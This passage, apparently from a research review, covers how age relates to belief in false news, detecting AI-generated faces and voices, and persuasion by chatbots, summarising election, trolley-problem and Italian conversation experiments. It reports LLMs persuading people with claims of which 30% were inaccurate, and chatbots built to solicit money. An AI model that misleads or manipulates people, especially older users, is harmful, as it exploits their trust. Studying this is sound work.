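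Older adults may see more false news partly because they read more news of every kind. People aged 60 and over also made about 14 more visits to mainstream news sites than the youngest group. But dubious sites made up a larger share of the older group's news visits, so reading more news explains only part of the difference.

People may also share stories they don't believe, and Guess and colleagues had no record of whether users thought the articles were true. *Ability of detecting and willingness to share fake news* (2023) found the reverse age pattern in surveys in Germany and the United Kingdom, where younger respondents shared fake news more often, mostly by accident. Those surveys relied on respondents' answers, while the American studies recorded what people did online. The countries also differ, so it is hard to know which difference explains the reversal.

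Poor digital skills are the most popular explanation, but there is little evidence for or against it. Lyons and colleagues did not measure these skills directly. They gave a random half of the people in one survey ten tips for spotting false news, reasoning that the tips should help most where skills are weakest. The tips improved discernment by about 0.13 points on average, and the estimated extra benefit for people aged 60 and over was close to zero. But the margin of error on that estimate was about 0.15 points either way, so the tips could have helped older people twice as much as younger ones without the study detecting it.

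A decline in reasoning does not explain the evidence on age and misinformation well. In *The age of misinformation*, Ramos and Van Boven (2026) found that measures of how people think, including a test of whether they question an intuitive answer, did not account for the link between age and partisan sharing. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), Lyons reported in a lecture that scores for this kind of reflection rise with age, but that reflection does less to help older adults reject false news. Puebla and colleagues asked 634 people, mostly students, to remember a five-digit number while judging headlines about COVID-19, and found that the extra load did not make them believe more false headlines. Briefly distracting students is a poor model of ageing, but the result does not support the idea that limited working memory alone makes people gullible.

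The evidence for partisanship is stronger. Ramos and Van Boven asked 697 people in Brazil and 1,716 in the United States, around the 2022 elections, whether political headlines were true and how likely they were to share them. One false headline was that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, according to CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025). Age did not reliably predict how well people told true headlines from false ones, but it did predict how strongly they favoured headlines that suited their own side, both in what they believed and in what they would share.

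Lyons and colleagues found the same bias. Respondents under 30 rated false headlines 0.48 points more accurate if the headlines suited their party, and those aged 60 and over rated them 0.63 points more accurate. Older respondents were also worse at telling mainstream headlines from "hyperpartisan" ones, which are heavily slanted but which fact-checkers have not rated false. Compared with respondents under 30, those aged 30 to 44 scored 0.04 points lower on this measure, those aged 45 to 59 scored 0.11 points lower, and those aged 60 and over scored 0.17 points lower.

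Some of the conflict may therefore come from how researchers define false news. Headline tests usually use stories that fact-checkers have debunked, while browsing and sharing studies count every visit or link to a website listed as a fake-news source, including sites that mostly publish slanted stories about real events. In the 2016 Twitter data, 5% of the political links in people's feeds came from fake-news sites, but sites that published almost only fabrications accounted for just 0.7 percentage points of that.

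Headline tests may also overstate how well older partisans spot false stories, because the tests balance the political slant of those stories. According to conference notes on snurb.info, most dubious content in the United States leans right, so an older Republican can score well on a balanced test by rejecting false stories that favour Democrats, which she would seldom see outside the test.

Suppose a 30-year-old believes 35% of the false headlines that favour her party and 25% of those that favour the other party, while a 70-year-old believes 40% and 10%. In a test with equal numbers of each kind, the 30-year-old believes 30% of the false headlines and the 70-year-old 25%. But if 90% of the false headlines in their feeds favour their own party, the 30-year-old believes 34% of them and the 70-year-old 37%.

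This reversal requires older partisans to believe more of the false headlines that suit them than younger partisans do, and it's unclear whether they do. In the surveys used by Lyons and colleagues, people aged 60 and over rated these headlines 0.07 points lower than people under 30 did in the first round, and 0.07 points higher in the second. They more consistently gave lower ratings than people under 30 to false headlines that did not suit them.

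Partisanship is also a limited guide to persuasion by chatbots. An older person may accept a slanted political claim that favours her side, whether it comes from a chatbot or anyone else. But partisanship is almost no help in predicting whether a chatbot could persuade an 80-year-old to invest in a risky fund, because neither party has a position on the fund.

### Repetition and memory

People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen or heard before, even if it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the six studies where Sultan and colleagues could measure familiarity, participants were much more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar. Familiarity did not reliably improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

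The effect of having seen a headline before may grow with age. Lyons (2023), in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, re-analysed the same three surveys from 2018, using the 8,730 people who took part in both rounds. Each person rated a random selection of the headlines in the first round and the full set in the second, so the headlines they had already seen were chosen at random. Seeing a headline before raised its perceived accuracy more among older people. The increase was largest at age 60 and over, especially for false headlines.

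In the first round, people aged 60 and over rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than people under 30 did. In the second round, the difference was 0.05 points. Repetition may therefore have made the older respondents somewhat less sceptical.

Other studies have found little or no age difference. Craig and Vijaykumar cite an experiment in which repetition had a similar effect on younger and older adults, and van der Linden and colleagues conclude only that the effect occurs across age groups. They add that belief rises most over the first few repetitions. If this also holds in conversation, a chatbot could make a false claim more believable by repeating it only a few times.

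Misleading information can also change what people remember. In *Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation*, Guo, Peng and Zhu (2025) showed pictures of events such as a robbery to 30 students in Beijing (average age 23) and 30 local residents (average age 70). An hour later, participants read accounts of the events that contradicted some details of the pictures. They then took two tests on what the pictures had shown, the first in words and the second with pictures. In both tests, the older adults reported more false memories than the students.

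The students had almost three more years of education on average, and with 30 people in each group, the size of the difference in false memories is uncertain. But the result is consistent with an earlier meta-analysis of 3,534 people, which Guo and colleagues cite, that found adults over 65 were moderately more prone to such false memories. In an experiment by Marche and colleagues, however, older adults reported more false memories than young adults when both groups had watched the original events repeatedly, but fewer when they had watched them once.

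Knowledge may explain why older adults can do well with headlines and badly on these memory tests. Someone who has followed the news for fifty years can often tell that a story is implausible, but general knowledge is much less help in remembering whether a thief's wallet was brown or black. Similarly, an 80-year-old may know that every fund carries some risk, but misremember the charges listed in a brochure after a chatbot has misquoted them.

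### Health claims

Exposure to dubious health information also rises with age. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons, King and colleagues, 2026) combined survey answers with browsing records from 1,059 American adults. Few people saw much low-credibility health content, but older adults saw more, and not only because they did more health-related browsing. People who believed inaccurate health claims were also more likely to come across such content. The University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* adds that the records covered four weeks and that visits to low-credibility sites were especially common among older people on the political right.

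Personal experience may matter more than age for belief in health claims, at least before 50. In *Age differences in susceptibility to stroke-related health misinformation on social media*, Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) asked 320 Chinese adults, nearly all aged 21 to 30 or 41 to 50, to judge 50 statements about strokes adapted from posts on the social media platform Weibo. The researchers expected the middle-aged group to be worse at telling true statements from false ones, but did not find this. The two age groups also did not differ overall in response bias, the tendency to judge statements true or false regardless of their accuracy.

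The exception was younger people with a personal or family history of stroke. They were more willing than other young people to call statements true (their c was 0.19 lower). Li and colleagues suggest that the emotional force of the experience made them more receptive, and that they may have preferred believing a false warning to missing a true one. Middle-aged people with the same history did not show as clear a shift.

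In a second experiment, participants saw a correction after each false statement. They became more sceptical than a similar group from the first experiment, but no better at telling true from false. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Hardly anyone in the study was over 50, so it cannot show whether susceptibility to health claims rises again in old age.

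### Recognising AI-generated text, faces and voices

People may also have to judge whether a person they see or hear is real. This matters less when someone knowingly types to a chatbot than when, for example, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandson and ask for money.

Most of the evidence on age and written text is about young people. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026) reviews a study of people aged 13 to 23, who could not reliably tell AI-written text from human-written text. Older participants and those at college did better, but schooling increases with age over these years, so either could explain the difference. In another study in the review, participants with an average age of 40 were also largely unable to tell the two apart.

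Older adults do worse than younger adults at judging whether faces are real. Earlier research found that people often judge AI-generated faces to be more real than photographs of actual people. *When fakes feel real* (2026) found this error in both younger and older adults, but more strongly in the older group. Lower activity in part of the insula, a brain region, was associated with a stronger impression that the faces were real. This link did not differ by age, so it does not explain the age difference. *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* (2026) reports a similar age difference for pictures of people after dental treatment. Older participants were more likely to mistake AI-enhanced pictures for real ones, as were participants who trusted AI's answers more.

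Older adults also have more difficulty recognising AI voices. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function Is Associated with an Age-Related Reduction in AI Speech Recognition* (2025) found that middle-aged and older adults were worse than younger adults at telling whether a person or a computer had spoken a sentence. The analysis included only sentences in which the listener had caught every word, so hearing loss did not explain the difference. People who were better at recognising emotion from the melody and rhythm of speech were also better at recognising AI voices, and both skills were weaker in the older group. The review of trust in language models describes a German-language study of people aged 18 to 64 that found the same age pattern for AI-generated audio.

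Detection of AI-generated faces and voices gets worse with age in adulthood. Most of these studies compared a younger group with an older one, so they can't show whether the trend changes direction at some age in between. Combining them with the results for text would not establish that teenagers and older adults are the easiest to deceive, because the young people were judging text and the older people were judging faces and voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) found that even faces and voices do not draw on one general skill. Testing whether people in between are the hardest to deceive would require the same task at every age from the teens to the eighties. None of these age comparisons used video, where the pattern could differ because viewers can check the face against the voice.

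## What chatbot persuasion experiments show about age

Experiments with tens of thousands of adults have measured how much LLMs persuade people on average, but there is little evidence on how that effect varies with age. The two clearest results point in opposite directions. During an election in Poland, chatbots persuaded older participants less than younger ones. In a laboratory in Japan, older adults changed their moral judgments somewhat more than students did after reading an argument by ChatGPT.

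### The average effect

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 LLMs, and then rated the statements again. The LLM argued for a position chosen by the researchers. On average, participants agreed with this position 9.4 points more than a control group that had no such conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with it, the effect was 15.2 points.

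GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the average effect rose to 15.9 points. In these conversations, the LLMs made about 22 checkable claims each time, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

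On this scale, an age difference half as large as the average effect would be about 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues provide one indirect check for such differences. Their participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, did not match the UK population, so the researchers repeated their main analyses with weights that corrected for age, sex and education. The results barely changed.

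This makes a very large age difference less likely, but it is a weak test. Suppose people over 65 make up 5% of a sample and 24% of the population, and a chatbot moves them by 6 points and everyone else by 10. The average effect would be 9.8 points in the sample and 9.0 after weighting, a change of less than a point even though older people respond 40% less. If the effect were high among the youngest and oldest adults and low among those in between, weighting might not change the average at all.

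The results on personalization are also only indirect evidence about age. In two of the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some LLMs personal details about the participant, including age, gender and political views. Across all their methods of personalization, tailoring the argument added only about 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Different people therefore do not seem to need very different arguments. But the same argument could move 25-year-olds twice as far as 75-year-olds, and measuring the effect of tailoring would not detect this difference.

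Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments, without chatbots, in which new information moved people's political attitudes by similar amounts whatever their demographics or starting beliefs. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, their effects might also be similar across ages. Testing this requires separate estimates for different ages.

### Chatbots in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) made such estimates as part of a study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100. They also chose the policy issue (or, for some of the Americans, the personal quality in a candidate) that mattered most to them and explained their choice. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly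 assigned to support one of the two candidates.

The table gives the difference in final preference between people whose chatbots supported opposing candidates. In Canada and Poland, some chatbots had instructions not to use facts or evidence.

| Election | Participants | Difference with standard instructions (95% confidence interval) | Difference without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
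| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 points |

Each difference combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of one chatbot is roughly half as large. In Poland, for example, the standard chatbot supporting Karol Nawrocki raised participants' preference for him by about 5 points. These single-chatbot effects are smaller than the 9.4 points in the British experiments, where the comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

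The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. In Canada, the share of participants who chose Mark Carney was 8 percentage points higher after talking to a chatbot that supported him than after talking to one that supported his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. In the United States, the same difference for Kamala Harris was 3 points. About a third of the effect on Americans' preferences remained more than a month later.

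The effects depended heavily on the topic. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues asked 501 people about a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Among those without a strong initial view, support was 23 points higher after talking with a chatbot that favoured the proposal than after talking with one that opposed it, eight times the difference for Harris and Trump. Rand (2025) suggests, in the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that the American election effects were small because participants had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris.

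### How a causal forest estimates effects for different people

To find out who responded most, Lin and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups of people with different treatment effects. They had recorded 18 characteristics of each Polish participant and 19 of each Canadian, and dividing participants by one characteristic at a time could have missed combinations that mattered.

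A causal forest consists of many decision trees. To build one tree, the computer takes a random part of the sample and looks for the characteristic and cut-off that divide it into the two groups whose effects differ most. Suppose the effect is 12 points among people under 45 and 7 among older people, and 10 points among graduates and 9 among everyone else. The computer then splits by age, because the effect differs by 5 points between the age groups and by only 1 point between the education groups.

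The computer repeats the search within each group. It might split people over 45 by whether they trust AI, because the effect is 9 points for those who do and 5 points for those who don't. It stops when the groups are too small to divide. In this example, the tree's estimate for a 60-year-old who trusts AI is 9 points.

A single tree is unreliable, because a slightly different sample could have produced different splits. The forest therefore combines hundreds or thousands of trees. Let x stand for a person's characteristics, such as being 60, trusting AI and having a degree. Each participant i receives a weight, α_i(x), which is larger the more often the trees put that participant in the same final group as someone with characteristics x. If Y_i is participant i's preference after the conversation, a simplified version of the estimate is:

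Average with chatbot A: Ȳ_A(x) = Σ α_i(x)Y_i / Σ α_i(x), summed over people who talked to chatbot A

Average with chatbot B: Ȳ_B(x) = Σ α_i(x)Y_i / Σ α_i(x), summed over people who talked to chatbot B

Estimated effect: τ(x) = Ȳ_A(x) − Ȳ_B(x)

This estimates the conditional treatment effect for people like the 60-year-old. Forests usually choose splits using one set of people and estimate effects using another, because the split that looks best in a sample tends to exaggerate the true difference.

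The method suits research on age because it does not assume that the effect follows a straight line or any other particular curve. If the effect were high at 25, low at 50 and high again at 75, the trees could split the sample near 35 and again near 65. A forest can still miss this pattern if the sample contains few people at either end of the age range.

Lin and colleagues summarized each forest in two ways. First, they ranked the characteristics by importance, which depends on how often and how early the trees split on each one. Then they plotted how the estimated effect changed with each important characteristic while holding the others at their medians. They made these plots with data they had not used to build the forest.

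### Age in the Polish and Canadian results

In Poland, age ranked first, and the estimated effects were smaller for older participants. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first, and the effects were larger for participants who trusted AI more. Rand reports "some evidence" that the effects were smaller at older ages, and no evidence that they varied with gender, education or race. Political involvement and trust in AI were more consistent moderators than age across the experiments, and people who were more involved in politics responded less.

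The Polish result partly supports the common belief that people become harder to persuade as they age. The smaller effect among older participants could reflect a steady decline, or a drop after early adulthood that then levels off. There could even be a small rise in old age, as long as the oldest people still responded less than the youngest. Lin and colleagues did not separately test for such a rise.

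Ranking first does not by itself show that a characteristic changes the effect, because some characteristic has to come first even if the effect is the same for everyone and the trees are fitting noise. Importance rankings also tend to favour characteristics with many possible cut-offs. A tree can split a sample by age at dozens of points, but by gender at only one or two. This gives age an advantage over gender, but not over trust in AI, which participants rated from 0 to 100.

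The Polish forest used data from 1,061 people, in the conditions where the chatbot had either standard instructions or no specific instructions on how to persuade. Judging by the margin of error for the average effect, a direct comparison of the younger and older halves of this group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 points, which is two-thirds of the average effect. If half of the people had been used to build the forest and only the rest could be compared, the difference would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection.

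The plots are also of limited use for deciding whom to protect, because they hold everything except age constant. If many older people respond differently because they rarely use AI, the plots leave out that part of the difference.

Lin and colleagues label the forests as exploratory, meaning that they did not commit to these analyses before seeing the data. An earlier version did not make this clear, and a referee asked them to clarify it, according to the peer review file. The Polish age result is therefore a good reason to test for a decline in a new sample, but it is much less secure than the average effects, which came from analyses planned in advance.

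### Older adults and the trolley problem

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied age directly in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, testing 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 at Kobe University in Japan. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

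Participants rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person, from 1 to 6. The experimenter later reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view. The researchers had prepared one argument for each side of each dilemma, so everyone who started on the same side saw the same text. Participants read the argument aloud and gave a new rating. A change counted as a reversal if it crossed between the "inappropriate" and "appropriate" halves of the scale, in either direction.

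| | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Reversed their judgment in the footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |
| Average confidence in first judgment, switch dilemma (1–5) | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Average confidence in first judgment, footbridge dilemma (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Had used an LLM before | 84% | 12% |

The older group reversed its judgments more often in both dilemmas, but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Tamura and colleagues also measured how far people moved along the scale. Older adults moved significantly farther in the switch dilemma, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the footbridge dilemma.

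The sample was small, so the overall result is weak evidence for or against an age difference. In the switch dilemma, the odds of reversal (the number of people who reversed divided by the number who did not) were 2.1 times as high in the older group as in the younger one. In the footbridge dilemma, they were 1.4 times as high. By the researchers' calculation, the study could reliably detect only a ratio of about 3.5 or higher.

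The age difference in the switch dilemma was larger in an analysis that held confidence, perceived difficulty, cognitive scores, trust in AI and experience with LLMs constant. In that analysis, the odds of reversal were 4.6 times as high among older adults (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 15.5). One reason is that the older adults were more confident and confident people reversed less often, so holding confidence constant removes something that protected the older group. The same analysis showed no clear age difference in the footbridge dilemma.

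### Do weaker cognitive skills explain the change?

Before the experiment, Tamura and colleagues predicted that older people would change their judgments more than younger people when ChatGPT argued against those judgments, especially if they had weaker cognitive skills. Older people tend to save mental effort, so they might let ChatGPT do the reasoning for them, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. The researchers also considered the opposite prediction, that older people would change less because they might not bother to examine an argument against a judgment they had already made.

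All the participants had taken a standard intelligence test with ten parts. The students scored higher than the older adults on every part except vocabulary, where the difference was not significant. Among the older adults, those who reversed their judgment in the footbridge dilemma had scored lower on nine of the ten parts than those who did not. After adjustment for other factors, a person whose IQ was 15 points lower had about two and a half times the odds of reversing.

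These results only partly support cognitive offloading as an explanation for the age difference. Cognitive scores predicted reversal in the footbridge dilemma, where the age difference was unclear, but not in the switch dilemma, where older adults changed significantly more. Among the students, the scores did not predict reversal in either dilemma.

The older adults who reversed in the footbridge dilemma also did worse on vocabulary and general knowledge, which usually decline little with age, so their scores may reflect schooling or lifelong ability as much as mental decline. The IQ scores compare each person with others of the same age, so a low score does not show how much someone has declined since youth. The older participants had an average IQ of 116, above the population average of 100. If weaker cognitive skills make people easier to persuade, a more typical group of older adults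 might have changed more.

### Problems with the comparison

Like the death penalty study by Eaton and colleagues, the Kobe experiment had no control group, so people who answer inconsistently would appear to have been persuaded. If, for example, 10% of the students and 20% of the older adults would have reversed their answers to the switch dilemma without an argument, the argument would account for about 13 percentage points of the reversals among students and 19 among older adults. The age gap would shrink from 16 points to 6. A control group would have measured the actual rates, which are unknown.

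The study also had no group that read the same arguments attributed to a human. Tamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people, so the older adults might have responded just as much to a philosopher or a newspaper column. Some of them may also have changed their answer out of politeness, since the experimenter had just reminded them of it and then shown them an argument against it.

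Experience with LLMs differed so much between the students and the older adults that its effect is hard to separate from that of age. All but nine of the students had used an LLM, compared with only nine of the older adults. An older person seeing ChatGPT for the first time might regard it as an authority, or be impressed because it is new. In the adjusted analysis, experience did not predict reversal, but the estimate was very uncertain. In the switch dilemma, experienced users' odds of reversal could have been anywhere from less than half to about four times those of other participants.

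The experiment included nobody aged 29 to 64. Even if the older adults really were more persuadable, the data can't show whether susceptibility rises steadily with age, stays flat until 65, or, as Visser and Krosnick's fitted curves suggest, is lowest in midlife. These patterns have very different implications for a 45-year-old.

A reversal was not necessarily a mistake, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer and the arguments were reasoned and considered the question from five perspectives. An older woman who changed her mind may have deferred to a machine, or she may have heard a good point she had not considered.

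### Why the main results point in opposite directions

The table lists the results that bear on age. Lin and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues drew theirs from live conversations, and Tamura and colleagues drew theirs from fixed arguments.

| Study | Ages | Task | Result for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Adults | Choosing between presidential candidates | Smaller effects for older participants (exploratory) |
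| Lin and colleagues, Canada | Adults | Choosing between party leaders | Trust in AI ranked above age (exploratory) |
| Tamura and colleagues, switch dilemma | 19–28 and 65–83 | Judging a moral dilemma | Older adults changed more |
| Tamura and colleagues, footbridge dilemma | 19–28 and 65–83 | Judging a moral dilemma | No clear difference in how far people moved |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK | 18 and over | Rating statements on political issues | Average effect almost unchanged after weighting by age, sex and education |

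Unreliable answers could explain part of the conflict. In the election experiments, random changes in people's answers should be about equally common whichever candidate the chatbot supported, so they cancel out when the two groups are compared, but in the Kobe experiment they count as persuasion. If older people's answers are noisier, this alone could produce an apparent rise in persuasion with age in Kobe without affecting the decline in Poland.

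The topics may matter even more. A 70-year-old Polish voter has lived through decades of elections and probably has settled views about the parties, if not about every candidate. Three rounds of messages add little to what she already knows. Hardly anyone has spent decades thinking about trolley problems, so a 70-year-old has no such advantage over a student on that topic. Older people may therefore be harder to persuade only on subjects where their experience has given them strong attitudes.

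People who were more politically involved responded less to the chatbots, which fits this explanation. But the age difference in Poland remained when the forests compared people of different ages with the same political interest and involvement. Prior attitudes can explain that difference only if older people also held stronger views in ways those measures missed, such as being more certain or already knowing more about the candidates.

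Older participants in the Kobe experiment may also have moved further because the arguments suited values they already held. In the switch dilemma, 65% of participants first approved of sacrificing one person to save five, so most participants then read an argument against it. Tamura and colleagues cite earlier research in which older adults gave more weight than younger ones to moral rules, such as the rule against killing. Arguments that appealed more to students could have reversed the age pattern.

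The experiments also differed in how much of the message people took in. Participants in Kobe read the argument aloud, which made it hard to skip or skim. In McGuire's model, this raised reception at every age, so any remaining age difference would come mainly from yielding. In the election experiments, participants could skim the chatbot's messages. Facts accounted for most of the effect in Poland, and someone who reads slowly or tires of reading many claims at once might miss many of them. Older Poles could have been less affected because they took in less, even if they were just as willing to accept what they read.

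No published comparison shows whether conversation's persuasive advantage over fixed text is the same at all ages. The advantage could be larger for older people because a chatbot can explain a point again, or smaller if they find typing awkward and write little. Tailoring the argument to the participant probably explains little of the Polish result. When Lin and colleagues instructed some of the Polish chatbots to use only arguments with broad appeal, the average effect fell by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

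The two studies also recruited different kinds of older people. Lin and colleagues used online panels, whose older members can at least use a computer well enough to complete surveys. The older adults in Kobe originally came from a random sample of the city's register of residents, and most had never used an LLM. The results could both be correct if older people who are at ease with computers resist chatbots and those who are not at ease tend to defer to them.

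National differences could also explain the conflict, but with only one country on each side, their effect can't be separated from that of everything else that differed. The leading moderators differed even between Poland and Canada, where the researchers used nearly the same method. The most informative next experiment would recruit adults of all ages both online and offline, and have each discuss a familiar political question and an unfamiliar one with a live chatbot. If strong attitudes explain the Polish result, older participants should shift their views less than younger ones on the familiar question but not on the unfamiliar one. If familiarity with technology explains the conflict, older people recruited offline should shift more than those recruited online on both questions.

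## Traits that predict persuasion alongside or instead of age

The Polish and Japanese experiments may have found different age patterns because age is a proxy for other traits. A 70-year-old may trust AI less than a 25-year-old does, or be less inclined to go along with what others say. If such traits determine who changes their mind, the age pattern in any sample depends on the traits of its older members.

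### How a trait can carry an age effect

A trait mediates the effect of age on persuasion if it changes with age and also changes how strongly people respond to persuasion. Some traits meet only the first condition. Grey hair, for example, becomes more common with age but does not affect how easily people are persuaded.

Suppose researchers measure trust in AI from 1 to 5 and compare 75-year-olds with 25-year-olds. Let a be the difference in average trust between the two groups, b the number of points that a chatbot's effect rises with each extra point of trust, and d the age difference in the effect among people who trust AI equally. In the simplest model:

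Age difference in the chatbot's effect = d + a × b

The values in this table are invented.

| Role of trust | a | b | d | Age difference in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the whole age difference | −1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Merely varies with age | −1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Affects persuasion but does not vary with age | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Hides an age difference | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When trust in AI accounts for the whole difference between the age groups, age has no effect among people who trust AI equally. The 75-year-olds are still harder to persuade on average, because they trust AI less. Someone who saw only the result for equally trusting people might wrongly conclude that the two age groups respond alike.

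In the last row, older people respond more than younger people with the same level of trust, but older people are less trusting overall, which cancels out the difference. In the Kobe experiment, confidence may have partly hidden an age difference in the same way.

### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

The most detailed evidence on personality comes from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a study of 770 Italians aged 18 to 69. In spring 2025, each participant had four weekly conversations about one topic with one LLM. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation, and the LLMs were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and a Mistral model.

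Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their own view. The LLM had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in what they wrote, keep its replies short and never let them change the subject. It had no assigned side to argue for, so participants could change their opinions in any direction.

Before each conversation, participants answered questions about their trust in LLMs, their personality and their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thought. Afterwards they used a slider to rate how much the conversation had changed their views. They also rated the strength of their original arguments and how human the LLM seemed, and divided a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity.

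Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, looked for characteristics that predicted these answers. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, as the causal forest in the election study does, but predicts people's answers rather than the effect of a treatment. Trust in LLMs was the strongest predictor of self-reported opinion change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change.

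People who enjoy thinking may take in more of an argument, in McGuire's terms, which could explain the link between need for cognition and persuasion. If the argument is good, thinking about it carefully can lead to more persuasion, even though these people might also be expected to find more flaws in it.

Age was a key predictor of every outcome except opinion change. Older participants rated their original arguments as stronger and found the LLM more human. The higher argument ratings could mean that older people resisted the LLM better, but they may have been more convinced before the conversation. Participants rated their arguments only after each conversation, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

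The result for opinion change also doesn't show that age is irrelevant. The forest included age alongside trust, personality and dozens of other characteristics, so age might have had no relationship with reported change, or it might have had one that trust explained. Refitting the model without the psychological traits would help to distinguish these possibilities, and Carrillo and colleagues have published the data needed to do this.

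### What an R² of 0.34 means

The forest predicted opinion change with an R² of 0.34. This statistic compares a model's errors with those from guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the opinion change reported after conversation i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average. R² is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average and 1 for a model that makes no errors. The forest's R² of 0.34 means its squared errors were 34% smaller in total than those from guessing the average. Its typical error was about 25 points on the 100-point slider, compared with about 31 points from guessing the average.

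An R² of 0.34 doesn't mean that the LLMs persuaded 34% of people. It also doesn't measure the contribution of psychological traits alone, because the initial 58 predictors included features of the conversations, such as their emotional tone.

The figure may overstate how well the forest would predict a stranger's answers. Carrillo and colleagues tested it on conversations they had left out when building it, but each participant contributed four conversations. If one person's conversations were split between building and testing, the forest's accuracy could partly reflect matching that person's combination of age, education and household size.

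A second model allowed each participant to have their own average level of reported change. In this model, the measured characteristics explained 17% of the variation in reported change, and adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 55%. Some people consistently reported more change than others, for reasons the questionnaires mostly did not capture. This could reflect a real difference in susceptibility or a habit of moving sliders further to the right.

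The sample also included only people who finished the study. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 remained after quality checks. People who dislike or distrust LLMs may have been more likely to drop out. If so, the results are a poor guide to how such people respond.

### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

Asking people how much they changed their minds is a weaker measure of persuasion than recording their opinions before and after a conversation. People may misremember their earlier view, or mistake an interesting conversation for a persuasive one. Personality can also affect the answer. An agreeable person may report a large change out of politeness, and someone who trusts LLMs may expect to have learned something from one. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the self-reports mainly as a sense of having been influenced.

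In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) found that this sense can be misleading. They recorded the opinions of 1,000 British adults before and after a three- to five-minute discussion with a GPT-5 model. The topics included space exploration and higher taxes on the rich. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a proposal and to behave like an extravert or an introvert.

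Participants rated the model as more persuasive when it argued for what they already believed, but they changed their opinions more when it argued against their views. This is partly unsurprising, since people who already agree have less reason to change their minds. Even so, the people who found the model most persuasive were often not the ones whose opinions it had changed.

The participants' own extraversion was not significantly related to how far their opinions moved. This conflicts with the Italian result, although the conversations in Italy were longer and spanned four weeks. The simplest explanation is that extraverts are more willing to say that a conversation influenced them. None of the three hypotheses Eder and colleagues set out to test concerned age.

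### The conflict over trust in AI

The evidence is mixed on whether people who trust AI are easier for it to persuade. Trust was the strongest predictor of reported change in Italy and, in an exploratory analysis, the most important moderator in the Canadian election experiment. But in an American experiment on resisting AI persuasion, trust did not predict who gave in.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of an LLM in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate model answers and choose between replies to earn a reward. Some exercises show how an LLM can use emotional appeals or personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

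The 274 participants then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money from them for no specific cause, and the third recommended hotels and labeled some of them "featured". Participants knew they would not lose real money. Researchers counted them as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel.

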